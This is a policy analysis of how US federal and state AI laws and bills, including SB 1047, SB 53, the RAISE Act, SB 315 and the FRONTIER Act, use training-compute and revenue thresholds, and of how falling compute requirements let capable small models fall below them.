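The order gave no reason for the lower threshold, but the case for it is fairly clear. A general model trains mostly on language, code and facts unrelated to biology, while a sequence model trains only on sequences. The sequence model can therefore become unusually good at designing proteins or genomes with a tiny fraction of the compute, and a threshold of 10^26 would miss it. Low compute is weak evidence of low risk in this field, even if it is reasonable evidence for chatbots.

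Several models have passed 10^23 operations. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, reported 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the largest version of ESM3, its protein model. Compute for the other models is estimated from their parameter and token counts. BioMap, a Chinese company, and its collaborators trained xTrimoPGLM on about 1 trillion protein tokens. The Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, trained the larger version of its DNA model, Evo 2, on 9.3 trillion tokens and the smaller one on 2.4 trillion.

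| Model | First released | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the biological threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM | 2023 | 100 billion | 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
| ESM3 (largest) | 2024 | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 |
| Evo 2 (larger) | 2025 | 40 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 |
| Evo 2 (smaller) | 2025 | 7 billion | 1.0 × 10^23 | About 1 |

All four are well below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and only ESM3 came out while the order was in force. The smaller Evo 2 is hard to classify because it is right at the compute threshold but has too few parameters to be a dual-use foundation model, and a collection of genomes is not really "broad data". The interim rule applied to "any model" above the thresholds, which suggests that compute would have decided whether Evo 2 was covered.

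The biological threshold also had weaknesses. It covered only models trained "primarily" on sequence data, so a model trained on many protein sequences and an even larger amount of ordinary text would have fallen under the general threshold. An operation count also does not reflect which sequences are in the training data. As a precaution, the Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from Evo 2's training data, which changes the risk but not the compute required for a given number of tokens.

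The order set this threshold before much evidence was available. It also commissioned a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine on how AI could increase biosecurity risks, including those from models trained on biological data. A reporting duty suited that uncertainty because it placed little burden on developers whose models turned out to be harmless.

### What Commerce did with the order

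The order also directed the Commerce Department to study models whose weights are widely available. In July 2024, the department's telecommunications agency published a report recommending that the government not restrict open weights at that time, but collect and evaluate evidence of their risks and be ready to act if the risks grew. The advice was explicitly provisional, so it gives only limited support to a permanent exemption.

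The order's reports would have contributed little to that monitoring. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released a week earlier, was the largest open model at the time but was well below the general threshold, so section 4.2 did not guarantee a report on it. The government could still have learned about it by other means.

In September 2024 Commerce's export-control bureau proposed a permanent reporting rule. Companies would have reported every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations and on large clusters, including those planned for the next six months. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than about 15 companies. The rule was still unfinished when President Trump revoked the order, and the bureau has not adopted it since.

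A separate rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, went further. Issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it mainly limited exports of AI chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Commerce exempted published weights, reasoning that the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. The exemption also had a practical reason, since an export licence can do little to control a file that anyone can download.

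Companies were to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Federal policy on new models has since relied on cooperation. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order establishing voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call.

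### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed attempt to put a threshold into federal law is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It keeps the figure of 10^26 operations and adds tests based on revenue and spending for the heavier duties. Both amounts are totals for the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

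| Developer | Test | Main duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo an annual independent audit |
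| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a federally licensed organisation to assess continually whether its safety measures are adequate |

A developer must meet both money tests to move up a level. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion but had no product to sell would stay at the lowest level, which requires neither an audit nor a safety framework. This is an odd result for a bill about catastrophic risk, because a lack of customers does not make a developer's model safer.

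The bill has no exemption for open weights, and publishing a frontier model's weights counts as deploying it. Publishing them after a closed release can be a "substantial modification" that requires a new report. But hardly any open model is likely to be large enough for this to matter. Even Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

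The compute count includes reinforcement learning and other later training, which could push some models over the threshold. It could also cover people the sponsors probably did not have in mind. If a developer one day publishes a model above 10^26, someone who fine-tunes it slightly will, on a literal reading, have produced a model whose total compute is also above the threshold. The EU avoids this by exempting most modifiers who use less than a third of the original compute, but the bill has no such minimum.

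It does have one provision that could apply to small models. If a frontier model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce may issue an order suspending or restricting it. Unless that order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model, including compressed ones, and any later model trained "in substantial part" on the first model's outputs. A distilled model could therefore be covered however little compute its own training took.

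Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, however, an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts together with them. A stranger who had already downloaded the weights and was working alone would not obviously be bound. The process also has to start with a frontier model, so the Secretary could not issue an order against a dangerous small model that was not derived from one.

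Commerce could raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The officials reviewing them every two years would have to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", but better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a model trained with 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to change the law. The 2023 order let Commerce move the thresholds either way.

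### Would federal law override the states?

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

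This override is broader than the bill's own duties. The headings of the restricted areas refer to "frontier AI", but the text beneath them covers any "AI model" and any company that builds one. Read literally, it would stop a state from making the developer of a small open model disclose its bioweapons tests, even though the federal law would impose no duties on that developer. A court might use the headings to read the clause more narrowly. If it did not, models below 10^26 would be exempt from this kind of duty nationwide, and states could not try a lower threshold.

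The bill grew out of a June discussion draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The corresponding section of the July bill has no end date.

### Anthropic's draft and the other bills

Anthropic has been promoting a different bill. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, and a company spokesperson said it represented the proposals in Anthropic's June policy framework (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). That framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026).

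The compute threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, and neither test distinguishes open models from closed ones. For a model as large as Kimi K3, the money test would probably decide whether the developer had any duties. A developer can meet that test through either revenue or spending, so a heavily funded laboratory with no product would be covered, while a small company would be exempt whatever it trained. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage (Fortune, 2026). The framework also acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense.

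Critics have focused on the draft's enforcement provisions. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that Commerce would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and could never set standards for the evaluators. The draft would override the same state frontier laws as the FRONTIER Act would, and would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After the backlash, Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

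Two Senate efforts would regulate dangerous models more strictly. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put systems above 10^26 operations through a federal testing programme before deployment, which includes open-source release. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that, a year later, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

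None of these proposals is close to becoming law. In September 2026, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page showed only that the House had referred the bill to two committees. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Until a federal law passes, the only binding compute thresholds for AI safety in the United States are in state laws.

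## How did California move from SB 1047 to SB 53, and what did other states copy?

California's first bill on frontier AI, SB 1047, would have required developers of very expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish information. The new law keeps the old bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, drops its cost threshold, and reserves the heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois have copied both numbers. None of the three laws imposes any duty on the release of a small open model, however high the developer's revenue.

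### The two tests in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". A model could meet that definition in either of two ways:

- its developer trained it with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, at a cost of more than $100 million
- its developer made it by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

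The cost included only computing, priced at the average market rate for cloud computing when training began, so a company that owned its chips could not claim a lower internal price.

Before training a covered model, the developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests. The developer could not have released the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

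An earlier version of SB 1047 had no cost test. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. During 2024 the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to drop the similar-capability test and add a requirement that covered models cost more than $100 million to train. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that this change "severely weakens" it.

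The cost test was meant to assure smaller developers that they would remain exempt. A threshold set in dollars, unlike one set in computing operations, does not start to cover companies with less money as computing gets cheaper. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds by regulation, but only the Legislature could have changed the dollar amounts, apart from adjustments for inflation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, stressed this point in response to fears that the bill would burden start-ups. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* likewise assured developers that they could ignore almost all of the bill if they spent less than the two dollar amounts and did not rent out a very large computing cluster.

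A model could meet one threshold but not the other. A training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would exceed the compute threshold. At the lower of the two rental rates given earlier, $7 million per 10^25 operations, it would cost $84 million, below the cost threshold, so the bill would not apply. At the higher rate of $17 million, the same run would cost $204 million and the bill would apply. A run of 8 × 10^25 operations at the higher rate would cost $136 million, above the cost threshold, but the bill would not apply because the run used too little compute.

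The cost test also made the agency's power to lower the compute threshold nearly useless for covering smaller models. If models trained with 10^25 operations had turned out to be dangerous, the agency could have lowered the threshold to match, but the $100 million test would still have exempted nearly all of them, because such a run costs $7 million to $17 million. Even at the higher price, $100 million buys about 6 × 10^25 operations, and at the usual pace of falling prices, it would have bought twice as many in about two years.

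The committee saw part of this problem. It thought GPT-4 was unlikely to cause a critical harm but found it "not unthinkable" that a model trained with 10^25 operations could one day cause one. It also warned that the Legislature might have to revisit the $100 million figure if a dangerous 10^26 model came to cost less than that to train.

### The dispute over open models

SB 1047 would not have covered any open model that existed when the Legislature passed it. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest, was trained with less than two-fifths of the threshold compute. The dispute was about future open models and the people who would build on them.

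Much of the criticism of SB 1047 concerned its shutdown requirement. Critics called the requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The bill's text addresses this criticism fairly well, since it required developers to be able to shut down only the models and copies under their own control. In its analysis, the committee assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain a "kill switch".

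Modified copies were a harder problem. The developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor "covered model derivatives" posed an unreasonable risk. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor how customers use the model and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Publishing the weights removes both options, so the company has to judge before release how others might modify the model.

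Under the June 2024 version of SB 1047, the original developer was responsible for fine-tuned copies of its model until someone else used 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that any developer could give a guarantee covering those copies. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, whereas OpenAI's guidance indicated that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, could begin to change a model's behaviour. That is about one part in 65 million of the original training text, so someone could alter a model substantially and remain far below the threshold at which they became responsible for it.

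The final version of SB 1047 counted a fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this meant that a cheaper fine-tune that removed a model's safeguards was neither a covered model nor a derivative of one. The developer's testing plan still had to assess the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, but the bill left it unclear how far the developer was responsible for the modifications people are most likely to make.

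### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". He wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

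The first objection implies that the bill should have covered more models, but the second implies that it should have required less of some models it did cover. A law based on tested capabilities and actual use might satisfy both, and Newsom called for rules based on evidence about where AI was heading. He did not name a dangerous small model or say how the state would find one.

Newsom could have pointed out, though, that SB 1047 had no lower threshold for biology models like the one in Executive Order 14110. A specialised biology model would have needed as much compute as a very large chatbot before the bill applied to it. The veto left that gap open and also blocked the proposed duties on large models.

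Defending the bill, Wiener said that companies building powerful AI would now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Legal Dive reported. Mowshowitz answered the complaint about use in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, on his blog thezvi. He argued that the state has to make developers build powerful systems safely because it cannot enforce rules on what people do with them afterwards. That argument is especially strong for open weights, which anyone can run in private.

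Transformer gave the most direct answer on small models. It argued that the abilities that worried legislators, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, did not yet exist in any model and would probably appear first in those trained with the most compute, which had consistently been the most capable language models. Regulators could test each new generation of the largest models and raise the threshold if they found no such abilities.

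This is a good argument for watching the largest models, but it only partly answers Newsom's objection. It concerns general language models, and he was also worried about specialised ones. It also covers only the first appearance of a danger. Better training methods may later bring the same ability to smaller models, which may be open, and the article set that question aside. It did suggest covering models with capabilities similar to those above the compute threshold. SB 1047 had contained such a clause before the sponsor replaced it with the cost test. Newsom's objection would have been much weaker if that clause had survived, at least for general models.

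### What the California Report advised

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. The report did not endorse any particular bill, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office.

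*SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the report's main advice on thresholds. The working group agreed with earlier researchers that "a single threshold metric is inadequate for governance", because AI systems and policy purposes vary. It compared possible thresholds by how early a developer can know whether it is covered, how easily anyone can measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on the first criterion, whereas user numbers are unknown until after release.

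The report cited the EU AI Act as a more flexible approach because the Commission can designate models below the compute threshold. The working group wanted policymakers to be able to update the thresholds and replace the measures themselves.

It also recommended judging AI by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. That standard doesn't depend on a model's size, so a small model that gives expert help with a pathogen to an amateur would add more risk than a huge one that repeats public information.

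### SB 53: the same number, lighter duties

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. This definition excludes most models built only for biology, however much compute they use, although Newsom had singled out specialised models as a danger when he vetoed SB 1047.

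The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it later. The law has no cost test, which removes the uncertainty about rental prices.

Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. All frontier developers must:

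- publish a short report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, giving its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions, along with a way to contact the developer
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury
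- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models.

The short report reveals very little about safety. A company could publish the weights of a frontier model, list the languages it handles and comply without ever testing the model for dangerous abilities.

The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Their reports on new models must summarise those assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use internally. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

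SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they handle such risks but, unlike SB 1047, does not forbid releasing a model that poses one.

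These lighter duties better suit a measure as crude as compute. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, notes that some opponents of SB 1047, including the investor Martin Casado and the former White House adviser Dean Ball, praised SB 53 as more balanced. OpenAI, Meta and Google still lobbied against SB 53, while Anthropic supported it.

The July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups. By September the threshold had risen to $500 million, with a lower tier of duties for developers who fell below it but exceeded the compute threshold.

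Revenue is a better test than training cost of whether a company can afford to comply, but still imperfect. A heavily funded laboratory with almost no sales would owe only the basic duties, as it would under the FRONTIER Act. A small subsidiary of a supermarket chain would owe the full set if it trained a frontier model, because the law counts the parent's revenue from every line of business.

Another change in those months mattered more for small models, because the September version limited developers' duties to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the July version, a company that trained one such model became a "large developer" with duties covering all its foundation models. It would have had to publish a report on each new model and explain in its safety protocol how it excluded any it considered harmless. A small open model from a leading laboratory would have been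 covered unless the laboratory gave a reason for excluding it.

### Finding (n)

In the findings that open SB 53, the Legislature explains why it acted and acknowledges what the law leaves out. Finding (k) supports tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Finding (n) adds that models from smaller companies, or models less advanced than the leading ones, could one day also create a serious risk of catastrophe, and that the state may then need more legislation.

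This is close to Newsom's objection to SB 1047. He treated the possible danger of small models as a reason to reject a law about large ones, while the Legislature used SB 53 to regulate the large ones first and left the rest for later. That order is reasonable if someone is watching for small models to become dangerous, but finding (n) gives nobody that job and places no duty on any developer.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July draft would have required the Attorney General to send the Legislature a proposal promptly after determining that developers with fewer resources, or well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The final law has no such duty. Its closest equivalent is a yearly review of the law's definitions by the Department of Technology, which can only make recommendations. SB 53 also has no counterpart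 to the EU's power of designation, so no state official can apply the law to a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### New York's lost clause on distilled models

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally covered some models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), the version the legislature first passed defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one made by "knowledge distillation" from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. Distillation means training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs.

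At the two rental rates, $5 million buys about 3 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^24 operations, so the clause could have covered models trained with as little as a thirtieth of the main threshold's compute. A small model like Qwen3-4B costs at most about $1.5 million to train, so the clause would not have covered it even if its developer had distilled it from a frontier model.

The clause would not have affected many start-ups either, because the act's duties applied only to "large developers", which had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A start-up that distilled one model for $6 million would have made a frontier model under the act without becoming a large developer. In practice, the clause would mainly have affected the smaller models of companies that also trained very large ones.

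Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed and replaced the original article. The new definition of a frontier model is almost word for word California's and contains no clause on distillation and no cost test.

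The text of the amended law does not support the advice in a National Law Review article that companies with revenue above $500 million still come under the act if they distill a frontier model.

New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 1047 and SB 53 before it, began with a way to cover some models below its compute threshold and ended without it. SB 1047 lost its test of similar capability, SB 53 lost its coverage of large companies' smaller models, and the RAISE Act lost its clause on distilled models.

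New York's amendment also replaced the $100 million spending test with California's $500 million revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. It cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed the ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

New York's law still differs from California's. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and large ones must file a disclosure statement and help pay for the office that oversees them. Accredited universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research. The penalty section mentions only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that failed to publish its report would apparently face no fine under it.

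The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the official print of the amended act, opens with ten findings. Most are adapted from California's, but none resembles finding (n), and none mentions danger from smaller companies or from models behind the frontier.

### Illinois adds audits

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It follows California's definitions but adds a yearly independent audit for large frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. California considered requiring audits in both of its bills but never adopted the requirement. The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's, but the audits and safety frameworks become mandatory a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts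 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | Compute threshold | Cost threshold | Revenue threshold for heavier duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | 10^26; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | $100 million; $10 million for fine-tuning | None | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 | None | $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
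| RAISE Act as first passed (New York) | 10^26; none for distilled models | $100 million; $5 million for distilled models; developer's total above $100 million | None | Replaced in March 2026 |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | 10^26 | None | $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 10^26 | None | $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027; audits from 2028 |

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the three laws apply to any developer, wherever it is based, whose frontier models are available to users in those states. That includes practically every major developer. The firm also cites a projection that more than 200 models will have passed 10^26 operations by 2030, compared with a handful in 2026. If so, a threshold written for a few laboratories will cover many more companies, and the revenue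 test will determine which of them owe more than the basic duties.

### A small open model under these laws

Suppose a start-up releases an open model like Qwen3-4B, trained with 8.6 × 10^23 operations, less than one per cent of the 10^26 threshold. SB 1047 would have required nothing of the start-up, and SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 require nothing either. The start-up does not have to test the model, describe it or report an incident if someone uses it to cause serious harm.

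The answer would probably be the same if the start-up had fine-tuned someone else's open frontier model. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power of their own to pass the threshold. A start-up that only lightly fine-tunes a model does not meet that definition, even though the finished model took more than 10^26 operations to train. This wording avoids a problem in the FRONTIER Act, which, read literally, could cover anyone who modifies such a model.

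The small model could also come from a large frontier developer, a company with billions in revenue and at least one model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Such a company already has a safety framework and staff who test for dangerous abilities, so testing one more model would cost it comparatively little. But its framework, reports and risk assessments only have to cover its frontier models. The states could have used the revenue test to treat this company's small models differently from the start-up's, but they use it only to decide which developers have extra duties for their frontier models.

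SB 53 encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their other foundation models. New York left that sentence out. California's whistleblower protection has a similar gap because it covers employees who warn of danger from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk from a frontier model. An employee who believed the company's small open model could help someone make a weapon would have to rely on other laws for protection.

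A model with few parameters can apparently still count as a frontier model if a developer compresses it from a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, by deleting most of the parameters and retraining the rest. California and New York both count the compute from the original training run as well as from any later modifications. If the developer instead trained a new model of the same size on the large model's outputs, neither definition would count the large model's compute. The two small models might have similar abilities, but only the compressed one would need a report before the developer published its weights.

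## How much capability now fits below the thresholds?

Developers need far less compute to reach a given level of ability than they did when lawmakers chose the thresholds. If the requirement has fallen threefold a year, which is towards the low end of current estimates, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP (the EU's upper threshold) in December 2023 takes about 3.7 × 10^23 in December 2026. A model with that ability can now stay far below the threshold. The size of the gap is uncertain because estimates of the yearly rate differ by more than a factor of ten, and small models still have real weaknesses.

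### Hooker's warning

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so lawmakers cannot know where to put a fixed threshold. She predicted that as small models improved, more of the models that regulators ought to examine would fall below it.

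Much of the evidence came from a public leaderboard for open models. In about two years, the best scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent. Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. Hooker attributed such results to cleaner training data, further training on instructions and human preferences, and better network designs, all of which raise performance with little extra training compute.

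These comparisons are based on parameters, so they overstate the problem for a law that counts compute. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about five times the compute of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller gap than in parameters. Small models improved partly because developers trained them with more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an index of its research, the amount of training data per active parameter in open-weight language models has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022.

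Even so, the main prediction has held up well. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* compares models on a composite of benchmarks from each period, scaling the best result on each benchmark to 100. DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4. Training V3 took about a sixth of the compute estimated for the original GPT-4. In 21 months, the compute needed to train a model at least roughly as good as the original GPT-4 fell from twice the EU threshold to a third of it.

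Among the largest models, too, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with a fifth of the training compute and came out about a month later, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho. This counts against the argument in *Transformer* that the most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

Hooker was less accurate on two other points. Hooker suggested that the next significant gain in efficiency would require "an entirely different architecture", but large gains came without one. Ho notes that DeepSeek-V3 does not look very different from GPT-2, which is almost six years older. Hooker also warned that a threshold set too high could become "decorative", since no deployed model had reached 10^26 operations, but Grok-3 passed that number within a year.

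Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on the essay, added that developers might deliberately keep their compute below a threshold and improve their models by other means. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated training compute, three per cent below the EU threshold, would be consistent with this, but there is no evidence that DeepSeek had the threshold in mind. Cohere trains models itself, so it had a commercial interest in the debate. The paper's basic concern has since become common. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls falling compute requirements the "most widely discussed structural threat" to this kind of regulation.

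### How fast the requirement is falling

Researchers usually call this fall "algorithmic progress", although better training data accounts for some of it. They express it as a yearly factor r, so an ability that takes C operations now will take C / r^t after t years.

The traditional estimate is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 a year. Ho and others calculated this in 2024 from language models released between 2012 and 2023, counting only the main training run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post, also cites a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and an estimate of about 3 from *The Price of Progress* (2025). *The Price of Progress* started from the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score, which had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It then looked only at open models, to remove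 the effect of competition on prices, and divided by the fall in hardware prices.

The agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it looks, because *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of using models, whereas the thresholds count the compute used to train them. These don't always change together. Training a small model on more text, for example, makes it cheaper to run for a given ability but takes more compute.

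More recent estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put about 200 models on a single scale by combining their scores on some 40 benchmarks. They then used statistics to separate the improvement due to extra compute from the improvement due to better methods and data, and estimated that better methods and data cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 6 a year. They also measured more directly how the compute used to reach a given level of ability fell over time. This gave yearly factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but they describe the method as "quite unreliable".

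Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used that direct approach with Epoch AI's compute estimates and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with record-low compute. The slopes ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year, with a median of 16× and an average, weighted by Scher's own judgement, of about 60×.

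A commenter objected that these numbers were largely due to two famously inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Scher removed both and got 16 and 44, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, so part of the measured progress may not be real. Overall, Scher expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be between 2 and 200.

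The two also made forecasts about DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The commenter predicted that by September 2026 some model would match its index score with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thirteenth as much. Though critical of the method, the commenter expected the compute needed to reach that score to fall sharply, but doubted that this would reflect an equal gain in real ability. Artificial Analysis has since issued new versions of the index, which makes the forecast hard to check.

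Ho's essay for Epoch AI reviews this work and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. The statistical models also wrongly assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. One critic calculates that correcting for this could make the yearly growth in Ho's own 2024 estimate as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* index, whose latest entry dates from September 2026, lists no newer estimate.

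The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Scher distinguishes progress at the frontier from "catch-up", which is how quickly other developers can reproduce an existing ability with less compute. Catch-up can be faster because later developers know that the goal is possible and can train on the outputs of stronger models. Catch-up is the relevant rate for small open models, and the low estimates mostly leave out these advantages, so they probably understate progress below the thresholds.

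### Does progress depend on scale?

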